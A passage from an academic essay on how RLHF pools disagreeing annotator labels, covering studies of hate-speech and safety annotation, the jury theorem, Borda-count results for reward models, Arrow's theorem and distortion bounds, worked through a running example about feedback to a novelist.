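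The 79% is also less striking than it looks, because it follows almost entirely from how readily people accepted replies. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%. If each judge had accepted every reply with that probability, regardless of its content, the chance that at least two of three judges accepted a given reply would be $3(0.65)^2 - 2(0.65)^3 \approx 0.72$. By the same formula, two or more of the three replies would then reach a majority on about 80% of prompts. Participants may well have had good reasons for accepting the replies, and the written comments suggest that they did, but the percentage cannot show that different replies appealed to people with different outlooks.

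With only three judges per prompt, one person's change of mind can create or destroy a majority. The researchers assigned judges at random, so a question about Sabah, in Malaysian Borneo, could have gone to three people from the peninsula. The single-winner rule also discards more than the usual reward model does. On 44 prompts, two or more replies tied for first place, and the rule has to discard all but one. A reward model could score the tied replies almost equally, and any loss would then come later, when training favours one of them.

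### Judgements of hateful and unsafe text

Minority readings are easier to look for in content moderation, where annotators judge whether something is wrong rather than which of two replies they prefer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed on roughly half of the posts. Among 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) had only "hateful" and "offensive" labels, so the annotators agreed that the text was objectionable but differed over how bad it was.

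That is more than an even share, because annotators could also have split over the other two pairs of labels or used all three. But it is weak evidence of differing values, since careless annotators would confuse neighbouring categories too. The researchers could test for carelessness because annotators had highlighted the words that justified their choice. For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. This overlap was more than half for 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. On average, annotators who disagreed about the label overlapped about as much as those who agreed (0.59 against 0.57, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

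So most dissenters had probably read the post and noticed the same things as everyone else. It is less clear that they had a considered view of where offence turns into hatred, because in a short post with one slur, almost anyone would highlight the slur, even someone who then picked a label in a hurry.

The researchers also trained a classifier on the majority labels. It matched the majority on 80% of undisputed posts but only 58% of disputed ones. This gap does not measure harm to the minority, because answers were scored against the majority label, and a classifier that matched the minority would also have scored badly. The classifier's confidence is more informative. When it was wrong about a post on the boundary between hateful and offensive, it gave its answer an average probability of 71%. The merged labels contained no sign that people disagreed about such posts. Two classifiers trained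 on the unmerged labels were less confident in their errors, but not significantly more accurate.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the rules that annotators apply. They used 350 DICES conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. For each conversation, 123 people had judged whether the chatbot's response was safe. A language model recorded features of each conversation, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. A second program then searched for combinations of features that predicted when an annotator would say "unsafe". One resulting rule might be that a response is unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject.

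To check the method, the researchers instructed one simulated annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the recovered rules reflected the difference. They found that some human annotators had misunderstood the task and marked conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot. Others understood the task but thought changing the subject was too weak a response to a harmful remark. The official safety labels treated such responses as safe, and the written policy was unclear on this point.

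The researchers then fitted rules to the majority view within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. The researchers compared each group's rules with those for the overall majority, and found that most groups had distinctive rules for identifying responses that the group considered unsafe and the majority considered safe. Training a model on the majority's labels would not teach it these rules. The overall vote came closest to the views of Gen Z, women, white people and people with college degrees, who were the largest groups in their categories.

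This is better evidence of an erased minority view than the Malaysian or HateXplain study provides, because it identifies what the outvoted people objected to. But the method can find only rules that make a response unsafe, so it would miss a group that thought the majority too strict. Each group's rules also come from a vote within the group, which hides dissent among its members. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the rules show what annotators disagree about, not why.

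They suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, so that a response counts as unsafe if any of these groups would flag it. That may be a sensible precaution for dangerous content. Applying it to kindness, however, could produce the bland reply that people fear from pooling. One camp would rule out F as cruel, the other would rule out E as misleading, and only the hedged reply M would be left.

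### When a dissenting label is a legitimate reading

An annotator who disagrees with the majority may have made a mistake, may have no settled opinion, or may be applying a different concept. Merging the labels can lose a minority reading only in the last case.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* defines an error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, a misunderstood instruction or a faulty interface. The annotators who judged the user instead of the chatbot made errors in this sense, even though they may have applied their rule consistently. But errors don't explain all disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings, whereas if it came from random slips, most people should have chosen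 the same answer, with only a few choosing others.

The second possibility is harder to rule out, because people will answer questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same survey question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar inconsistency in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases. One participant rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

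The researchers picked these 25 cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so they do not show how common empty labels are in general. On questions about values, unlike greetings, people mostly seemed to form a view on the spot, depending on which consideration came to mind. An annotator who understands both readings but has settled on neither might choose E on Monday because the novelist sounds fragile, and F on Thursday because five years is a long time.

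In a second dataset, most people's ratings were fairly stable when a request was reworded, but a sizeable minority of the labels depended on phrasing. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 chatbot requests for harmfulness, from 0 to 100, according to their own values. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of these requests that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a version about suppressing automatic shutdown.

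Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent annotators change majority votes. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. According to the paper's summary, filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests.

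Its appendix gives a lower figure. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and compared their verdicts with those based on all the annotators. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half of annotators flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3%, while drawing them only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The published figure probably adds these together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%, but only the 17 flips result from filtering out inconsistent annotators. Even some of those may not be due to consistency, because a random half of the annotators would also reverse some close verdicts.

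This measure has a more serious problem as a test of whether someone has an opinion, because requests on the same theme ranged from mild to dangerous. A person who rates everything about self-harm at 90 looks consistent, while one who rates a question about avoiding self-injury differently from a request for methods looks inconsistent. The filter may therefore remove people who judge more finely, or more permissively, along with people who answer at random. Since the people it removes tend to give lower harm ratings, a developer who used it to improve data quality could eliminate a minority interpretation. Asking the same question twice is a much safer way to test whether someone has an opinion.

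Even that test cannot identify the third possibility, that an annotator has a different concept, because people who each understand "helpful" in their own way can all answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend finding such differences by interviewing annotators, or by looking for questions that two groups answer differently even though they answer the rest alike. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical check of whether the labels in a task look more like attempts at one shared answer or like each person's own answer.

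Demographic details seem to reveal little about who holds which concept. In Li and colleagues' data, annotators' characteristics, including education, politics and moral outlook, explained about 2% of the variation in harm ratings. Combinations of characteristics raised this to 7%, while features of the requests explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation was between requests, which limits what any fact about the annotators could explain. Still, a developer who recruited a demographically balanced panel might miss many of the distinct readings, and would not notice the gap if they compared only group averages.

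Some apparent differences in concept are differences in how annotators understood their job. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that an instruction to check whether outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves open whose standard to use. One annotator may guess what the company wants, another may guess what most people would think, and a third may give a personal opinion. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends better instructions both when the existing ones are incomplete and when the answer depends on an annotator's values. In the second case, though, whoever writes the instructions would be settling the dispute, for example by defining "kind" as "encouraging".

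In the novelist's case, a developer could resolve much of this at modest cost by asking annotators about the manuscript twice, a week apart, then about someone's poems and someone else's business plan, and asking for reasons each time. An annotator who always picks the frank reply, and explains that false hope wastes people's lives, has an interpretation of kindness. One who switches between replies does not yet have one, and one who says that F was easier to skim was judging readability rather than kindness.

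### What annotators are for

Suppose the developer does all this and finds that 60 annotators in 100 stably hold the encouraging reading and 40 the frank one. Whether it loses anything by going with the 60 depends on why it consulted annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide how the model should behave.

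In the first role, dropping the minority's labels loses nothing of value to the designers, unless the minority understood them better than the majority did. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and choosing contractors partly for agreeing with them. If OpenAI wants its assistant to be encouraging, a contractor who prefers F is misapplying the company's standard, even if the preference is wise. If the designers instead wanted the model to respect several ideas of kindness, the 40 dissenters would be giving them information they had asked for.

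When annotators provide evidence of a fact, there is a well-known argument for trusting the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet published it in 1785, and it is now called the jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each of $n$ voters (an odd number) independently has the same probability $p$ of choosing correctly. The probability that the majority is right is

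$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which the voters who are right form a majority. If $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises towards 1 as the group grows. With $p = 0.6$, a single voter is right 60% of the time, while the majority of a panel is right 65% of the time with three voters and about 99% with 123. If a chatbot has stated the correct dose of a medicine and 40 of 100 competent annotators say it is wrong, the developer should normally side with the other 60. The 40 dissenting labels are errors, and removing them improves the data.

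The theorem fails if annotators tend to make the same mistakes. If everyone reads the same misleading instructions, or reacts to the same alarming phrase, 123 people may be hardly more reliable than one. The wording of the reactor requests probably had such an effect, since it shifted the average rating by 15 points. If $p$ is below one half, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. Coyne notes that people may be unable to foresee harms to others whose situations differ from their own. Most annotators might miss a coded insult that its targets would recognise at once, and outvoting the few who recognise it would discard the best available evidence of the correct answer.

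Annotators' labels can also be used as evidence of what a community thinks. Dropping the minority then always loses information, because the aim is to measure how opinion divides, in this case 60% to 40%. How much of that information survives depends on when the developer merges the labels. Taking a vote first and recording only that E won discards the 60–40 split. If the developer instead trains a reward model on all 100 labels, the gap between the scores of E and F still reflects the split, although it cannot distinguish two camps from general indecision.

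The jury theorem's arithmetic can also show how much a vote discards when people's readings differ and nobody is mistaken. Suppose a developer collects labels on many prompts like the novelist's, draws a new panel for each prompt from a population split 60–40, and keeps only the majority's choice.

| Annotators per prompt | Prompts on which the encouraging reading wins | Prompts on which the frank reading wins |
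|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 123 | 99% | 1% |

Most of the InstructGPT comparisons had one annotator per prompt, so there was no vote and the minority kept its full share of the labels. A majority vote among three annotators, as in HateXplain, removes only a little of that share, while a vote among a panel as large as the one in DICES removes nearly all of it. Recruiting more annotators to protect minorities can therefore backfire, since adding people to each vote makes the outcome less varied unless the developer also keeps the individual labels. Large panels are still valuable to researchers, who need many judgements of the same item to see a minority reading at all. Datasets with 100 or more raters provide these, as does Infinity-Chat, which has 25. The findings about majority votes apply only loosely to preference data with one annotator per comparison,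 where any erasure has to happen later in training.

Condorcet's argument applies only if there is a correct answer. In 1956 the philosopher Walter Bryce Gallie argued that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are essentially contested. People agree in general terms on what these concepts mean and that they are valuable, but disagree persistently about what counts as the best instance. Such concepts express approval and have several parts, which people can reasonably weigh differently. Gallie thought that some uses of a contested concept are better than others and that people support their uses with real arguments, but that no argument settles the matter for everyone.

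Kindness fits this description fairly well. It involves comfort, honesty, respect and concern for how someone's life will go, and the two groups of annotators rank these differently. One of Gallie's conditions fits less well, because he thought that people who use a contested concept recognise that others contest it, whereas the participants in Marti and colleagues' study usually assumed that most people shared their answers. Perhaps annotators would recognise the dispute once they saw it. If neither reading of kindness is the correct one, the 60 votes for E are not evidence that E is kinder, and the other 40 are not mistakes to average away. Coyne reaches the same conclusion for questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and there is no independent standard for settling the answer. Annotators cannot be witnesses on such questions, so they must either stand in for the designers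 or have authority of their own.

On Coyne's account, annotators' authority comes from who they are. A randomly chosen, representative group could act as a small legislature, with the developer agreeing in advance to follow its decisions. Such bodies commonly settle disputes by majority rule, and people who lose a vote may have good reason to accept the result, particularly if they can expect to win on other issues. The 40 who favour F would then lose the vote without being wronged. They would have a stronger complaint if they lost every vote on tone, or if the developer had removed panel members for disagreeing with the rest. Most annotator pools could not claim this authority, because developers recruit them for availability, skill or agreement with the company.

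Coyne advises splitting a judgement into parts and giving annotators the role that suits each part. In the novelist's question, whether the middle third drags and whether a publisher would take the book are at least partly matters of fact. The opinions of a few experienced editors who had read the manuscript would be better evidence than those of a thousand annotators who had not. Even if most annotators preferred to think well of the book, that would not make it publishable. Coyne would leave the tone of the reply largely to the developer, which has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people.

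The remaining question is whether it is kind to volunteer the bad news, and Coyne's comparison with a legislature only partly fits here. A legislature usually has to pass one law for everybody, but a chatbot can give different novelists different replies. A representative panel would therefore not have to choose between E and F for all of them. It could decide that the model should first ask the novelist what kind of feedback she wants, and both camps might vote for that. Annotators can't propose this in the labels developers normally collect, because they can only choose between the responses in front of them.

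## Mathematical results on pooling preferences

Developers rarely ask a panel to vote on a policy like this. They fit a reward model to the labels they have, which in effect applies an implicit voting rule to the disagreement between the two camps. Mathematicians have identified that rule, so it is possible to calculate when the hedged reply M would beat E and F.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

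Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval officer, proposed his voting method in the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Dividing its points by the most it could have earned gives its Borda score, the share of its pairwise contests that it wins:

$$B(y)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z)$$

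Here $m$ is the number of responses to a prompt, and $P(y\succ z)$ is the share of annotators who prefer response $y$ to response $z$.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to pooled labels scores $y$ above $z$ exactly when $y$ has the higher Borda score. They assume that the developer picks pairs uniformly at random and has unlimited labels, so the data show the true split for every pair. They also assume that the reward model can score each response independently of the others.

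The proof rests on one property of the best-fitting scores. With them, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the right total number of wins for every response:

$$\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function $\sigma(t)$ is the probability the formula gives that a response beats one scored $t$ points lower. If the left side were smaller than the right for some response, raising its score would fit the labels better, and if the left side were larger, lowering the score would. Since predicted wins rise with the score, a response that won more often needs a higher score to match its total.

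Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking tournament players. They also relax the assumption about pairs. If the developer draws responses from some other distribution, a response's Borda score is its chance of beating a response drawn from that distribution.

No real reward model meets these conditions exactly, because labels are limited and a single network has to score the replies to every prompt. The theorem describes which replies pooled labels would lead a model to reward without such limits.

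### When the hedged reply wins

Suppose 60% of annotators rank the replies to the novelist E, M, F, and 40% rank them F, M, E. E wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other replies, so it scores 0.60. M wins 40% against E and 60% against F, so it scores 0.50. F wins 40% against each and scores 0.40. The scores therefore rank the replies as the majority does. The fitted rewards for these labels are about 0.27 for E, 0 for M and −0.27 for F.

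With only these two camps, M never wins outright, whatever their sizes. Changing the split gains M as much support against one rival as it loses against the other, so M always scores 0.50. The larger camp's favourite scores more, and if the camps are equal, all three replies tie.

The Borda theorem fits poorly with the usual statement of the worry. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooling serves an "average user" who matches no real person, and illustrates this with a reward model that lands in the empty space between clusters of users. But in Gârbacea's own numerical example, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers, 40% prefer caveats, and the trained model becomes direct. The theorem supports this example, in which the majority wins, rather than the illustration of a model between clusters.

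M does win if some annotators like it best. Suppose 45% rank the replies E, M, F and another 45% rank them F, M, E. The remaining 10% put M first and split equally on whether E or F comes second. M then beats both E and F by 55 to 45 and scores 0.55, while E and F score 0.475 each.

| Annotators | E | M | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for E, 40% for F, everyone ranks M second | **0.60** | 0.50 | 0.40 |
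| 45% for E, 45% for F, 10% for M | 0.475 | **0.55** | 0.475 |
| 60% for E, 40% for F, with two weaker frank replies added | 0.60 | 0.55 | **0.70** |

With three replies, each annotator gives one point to the reply they rank first, half a point to the second and nothing to the last, and a reply's score is the average across annotators. M therefore scores above 0.50 only if more annotators rank it first than last. The three scores always average 0.50, so M must meet this condition to win outright. If both camps find hedging evasive and the two groups of 45% put M last instead of second, M's score drops to 0.10 and E and F rise to 0.70 each.

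When the condition holds, M can beat a reply that a majority ranks first. With 52% for E, 38% for F and 10% for M, E would win a direct vote against M, but M has the higher Borda score, 0.55 to 0.545, because it beats F by more than E does. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and they cite a long-standing criticism that Borda rewards bland options over distinctive ones. The criticism is right about such close contests, but if M keeps its 10%, E has the higher Borda score once more than 52.5% rank it first.

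The outcome also depends on which replies the annotators see. If the 60–40 example had two more frank replies, both clumsier than F, and everyone ranked them just below it, F would beat both every time and still beat E and M 40% of the time. Its score would rise to 0.70, while E's would stay at 0.60. The minority's reading would then win, although nobody had changed their mind about E and F. Developers usually sample the responses from a language model, so the number of clumsy frank replies depends partly on chance.

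Adding a near-copy of another reply can make the hedged reply, M, win. Suppose 54% of annotators favour E, 36% favour F and 10% favour M. E scores 0.565 and M scores 0.55. Now add a paraphrase of F that annotators like exactly as much as the original. M's score rises to 0.58 and E's only to 0.573, because M beats both F and its paraphrase by a wider margin than E does.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that standard reward learning is vulnerable to near-copies in general. The remedy, as Halpern and colleagues explain it, is to weight each response based on how much of the space of possible responses it represents. Several paraphrases then count for about as much as a single response. Someone still has to decide how to measure the distance between two responses, and a measure that mainly tracks topic may place an encouraging letter and a frank one about the same novel close together.

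Halpern and colleagues point out that taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. The clumsy frank replies then no longer help F, because E beats every rival by 60 to 40. However, this method discards the size of each majority.

So pooling favours the hedged reply only when more annotators rank it first than last, neither camp has much more than half the annotators, and the other replies in the comparison don't change the result. These conditions may well hold for some prompts, but pooling doesn't guarantee them. A developer could check them by counting how often annotators rank hedged replies first and last.

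### Preferences that count for too little

Borda scores depend on how many annotators prefer a reply, but not on how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company that runs it asks customers which answers they find more helpful. Some of the answers mention the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. Most of the customers are well off and prefer answers about other things, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves its answers for the majority but may leave poorer students unaware that they can afford college.

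Suppose that 80% of the students are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant benefits students by $0.2\times 20-0.8\times 1=3.2$ units on average. But four in five labels favor the answer that omits it, so the reward model scores the answer that mentions it about 1.4 points lower.

The average benefit is the expected utility of an answer. Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with its rank among the responses on offer, which drops information about how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not always consider this a defect, since a system that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For example, if one annotator objects extremely strongly to any criticism of a manuscript, there is some reason to count that objection as a single vote.

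Expected utility and Borda agree when annotators' judgements differ only through random errors that are equally large for every response. But when people have different values, no method can reliably recover expected utility from the pooled comparisons alone. For example, half of all users might value a response at 3 and the other half at −1, while everybody values the alternative at 0. The response is then better than the alternative by 1 point on average. If the values were 1 and −3 instead, it would be worse by 1 point. The labels split 50–50 in both cases, so no amount of data can distinguish the two cases.

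A proof in the same paper gives a better example of the bland outcome than the college chatbot. In it, 60% of people value a bold response at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Nearly everybody values a safe response at 3, and everybody values a dull one at 2. The bold response has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 and 2, and 60% of people prefer it to either alternative. Yet the safe response has the highest Borda score, 0.65 against 0.60 for the bold one, because 90% of people prefer it to the dull one. Pooling here favours the inoffensive response over one that is both more popular and more valuable, but only because the dull response is included. If annotators saw only the bold and safe responses, the bold one would win.

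Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much such errors can reduce average utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means users might get only half the average utility they could have had. Their model assumes that every response is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that a user chooses a response worth $u$ over one worth $v$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u-v))$, where $\eta$ measures how reliably people's choices follow their preferences.

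If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

At $\eta=5$, someone who finds one reply perfect and another worthless picks the perfect one more than 99% of the time. The limit is then about 2.5. To see why, suppose that a fifth of users think one special reply is perfect and all the others worthless. The remaining users find the special reply worthless and the others slightly useful, at 0.1. Because their preference is weak, members of this majority often choose the special reply anyway, and users split almost exactly 50–50 on every pair of replies. The labels therefore can't be used to identify the special reply, even though it is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, a ratio of 2.5.

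Standard reward learning can do worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 at $\eta=5$. For large $\eta$, it is at least about twice the unavoidable amount. These results apply when there is no limit on how far training can move the model from the reference model. If the model has to stay close, its worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $\eta$.

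The example behind that last result favours a tiny minority. Suppose annotators mostly compare replies $a$ and $b$ with a popular third reply, $c$, and seldom with each other. Both usually lose to $c$, but a few annotators who prefer $b$ to $c$ give $b$ slightly more wins than $a$. The reward model therefore ranks $b$ above $a$, even though most people prefer $a$. This would be harmless if the trained model answered with $c$. But if the reference model almost never produces $c$, the trained model is left with $a$ and $b$, and it answers with $b$. The paper constructs these populations to find the worst case and doesn't estimate how often anything similar occurs in real preference data.

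They also found that one method, Nash learning from human feedback, attains the best possible guarantee. It doesn't score each response. Instead, it trains the model so that no other model's replies would win more than half of the comparisons against its own. For the novelist, this would not bring back the minority's reading. Without a penalty for leaving the reference model, the Nash solution always gives the reply that beats every other in a majority vote, if there is one. That reply is E at a 60–40 split, and M when 45% favour each camp and 10% favour M. The solution mixes several replies only when there are ties or when majority preferences form a cycle, with one reply preferred to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first.

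### Who wants which reply

A single score doesn't force a blend, since a reward model can rate E and F equally highly, as it does when both camps rank M last. But the model cannot predict which novelist would want which reply, because pooled labels don't include that information.

Average utility can be much lower when a model doesn't know which type of user it is serving. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) consider two equally common types of user who prefer different responses. Each type values its preferred response at 1 and the other at 0. If the model has to treat everyone alike, average utility is 0.5, whether it always gives the same response or picks one of the two at random. If it can tell the types apart, it can give each user the response they prefer, which raises average utility to 1.

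People who worry about pooling often ask for more varied responses, which the coin toss would provide. It would expose more novelists to the frank reading, but half of all novelists would still get the reply they didn't want. If both types valued a hedged reply at 0.6, it would be the best reply to a stranger, so a bland answer may sometimes be a sensible response to not knowing who is asking.

Brodkey and colleagues designed a training method that uses whatever the system knows about the groups a user belongs to, which may overlap. Its guarantee matches the best one that Gölz and colleagues found, but applies to every group separately, not just to the population as a whole. They tried it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group would have gained 28% in utility from getting the best single choice for that group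 instead, compared with 8% under the new method.

Grouping people helps only if the groups predict what people want, and they may do this better for coffee than for kindness. Personal characteristics explained very little of the variation in Li and colleagues' harm ratings, so the novelist's age and education might not help a chatbot much in choosing whether to send her E or F.

Finding out that there are two camps takes much less information. One comparison per annotator cannot distinguish two camps from general indecision, but Halpern and colleagues report that two per annotator can be enough to work out how common each type of preference is, provided that preferences depend on known features of the responses in a fairly simple way. The developer has to record that the same person gave both labels, and pooling leaves that out. As a partial substitute, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose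 learning a distribution of scores for each response and treating a wide spread as a warning of disagreement.

### What any voting rule gives up

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can have all the properties people would want from it. He considered rules that turn any set of voters' rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. He required that if every voter prefers one option to another, the overall ranking must place the preferred option higher. He also required that the order of two options depend only on how voters rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow showed that only dictatorships, in which the result always follows the same voter, meet both requirements.

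Borda does not satisfy independence, which is why two clumsy replies could lift F above E. Gârbacea rightly cautions that Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, while RLHF uses continuous scores. But a reward model that meets the assumptions of the Borda theorem ranks responses as Borda does, so it has the same weakness.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, use an example of 23 voters ranking three options to show how much the result can depend on the rule for combining rankings.

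| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three respectable voting rules each elect a different option from the same ballots. Borda gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins despite having the fewest first places. Instant runoff eliminates C for that reason, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head majorities, which here form a cycle, since voters prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. The rule discards the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

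Voters can also exploit a rule by misreporting their preferences. At the 60–40 split, annotators in the frank camp prefer M to E, which would otherwise win. If more than half of them pretend to like M best, M overtakes E. If all of them do, M wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The hedged reply would then win even though nobody thinks it is the kindest. Conitzer and colleagues note that voters can sometimes benefit from voting insincerely under every reasonable rule, though this is harder when they don't know how others will vote. It would therefore be hard for paid annotators who see a few pairs at a time and never learn the totals, but might be easier for an organised group that rates a public chatbot.

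An election can produce any ranking of its candidates, but a reward model is more constrained because it has to score all responses with the same parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that standard training can then produce a model that ranks one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second.

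Their construction is easy to adapt to the novelist. Describe each reply by how encouraging and how detailed it is. Sixty per cent of annotators value both features equally, while 40% want less encouragement and don't care about detail. They compare three replies, which have the following values for encouragement and detail:

- P is (2, 1).
- Q is (1, 1).
- R is (0, 0).

The majority ranks them P, Q, R and the minority ranks them R, Q, P. Every pair splits 60–40, so the fitted scores are evenly spaced, at 0.54, 0.27 and 0. To produce these scores, the model has to give encouragement a weight of 0.27 and detail a weight of zero. The majority values the step from R to Q twice as much as the step from Q to P, because the first step adds detail as well as encouragement. This difference is missing from the labels, so the model gives detail no credit.

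A version of R at (−0.1, 0.2) is slightly less encouraging and rather more detailed. The majority prefers it to R because the added detail outweighs the lost encouragement. The minority prefers it because it is less encouraging. Yet the reward model scores it below R. Ge and colleagues show that the model can make this mistake even when its training data include the comparison everyone agrees on, if the difference between those two replies is small and the disputed differences are large.

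A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proved that similar failures are possible when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with limits on its parameters. When the score is a weighted sum, the failure can't occur if the differences between compared items are equal in size and evenly cover all directions in the feature space. This suggests that developers might avoid some mistakes by choosing better pairs to compare.

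These proofs show that the failures can happen, but not how often. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that large groups of annotators seldom agree unanimously, and they think the result matters more when a few written principles replace voters. Developers also usually train the features together with the final weights. The most relevant point for blandness is that these errors have no particular tendency towards the centre. In the example, the model undervalues detail, a quality neither camp objects to.

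The alternatives to standard training have faults of their own. Ge and colleagues studied a version that counts only which response the majority prefers in each pair. It reproduces the majority's ranking whenever a weighted sum of features can express that ranking, but no rule of this kind can always respect unanimous preferences in their setting. They then designed a rule that does both. It builds a ranking from the top down, each time choosing the response with the most majority wins among those that the features and any unanimous preferences allow. This rule lacks separability, which requires that two groups of voters who separately produce the same ranking also produce it when they vote together.

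Borda has merits by comparison. It respects unanimity when scores are unrestricted, and it takes the size of each majority into account. Any replacement will also break some attractive principle, so showing that pooling breaks one isn't a sufficient objection. A better objection is that developers adopted the rule as a by-product of a statistical formula, not because they thought it was a fair way to settle disagreements about kindness.

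Conitzer and colleagues propose that developers choose the rule deliberately. A jury could rank the replies to each prompt, and the developer could combine the rankings by a stated rule before training the reward model. Alternatively, the developer could train a model to predict how each kind of person would rate a reply, then combine the predicted ratings for a representative population. Averaging the ratings would let a strong minority need count, as in the college example, if people's ratings are honest and comparable. Using the median would give people less reason to exaggerate. If three annotators rate a reply 6, 6 and 3 out of 10, the third can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6.

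A developer might even choose a rule that favours compromise. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but multiplying users' utilities together favours the first response, which serves everyone moderately well. That may be the right choice for a question where a bad answer could do serious harm, and the developer could explain the decision to be cautious and others could criticise it.

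The rule need not pick a single winner either. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a system could select a small set of responses that together represent the voters and present them as a list. The novelist would then receive both the encouraging reply and the frank one, which together would give her a clear account of what works in the book and a clear warning about the middle third. M also indicates that readers will differ, but it contains neither a clear account nor a clear warning.

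## Mathematical results on how training amplifies a preference

Pooled labels determine which reply scores highest, roughly as a Borda count would. How often the trained model gives that reply depends on the last step of training, when the developer optimises the language model against the scores. If annotators split 60–40 in favour of encouraging novelists, the trained model could encourage six in ten of them or nearly all of them.

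### The solution of the training objective

The objective rewards a high average score and charges a price, set by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give its exact solution, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, outlines a short way to reach it. Take a single prompt, divide the objective by $\beta$ (which doesn't change which model does best) and write out the penalty:

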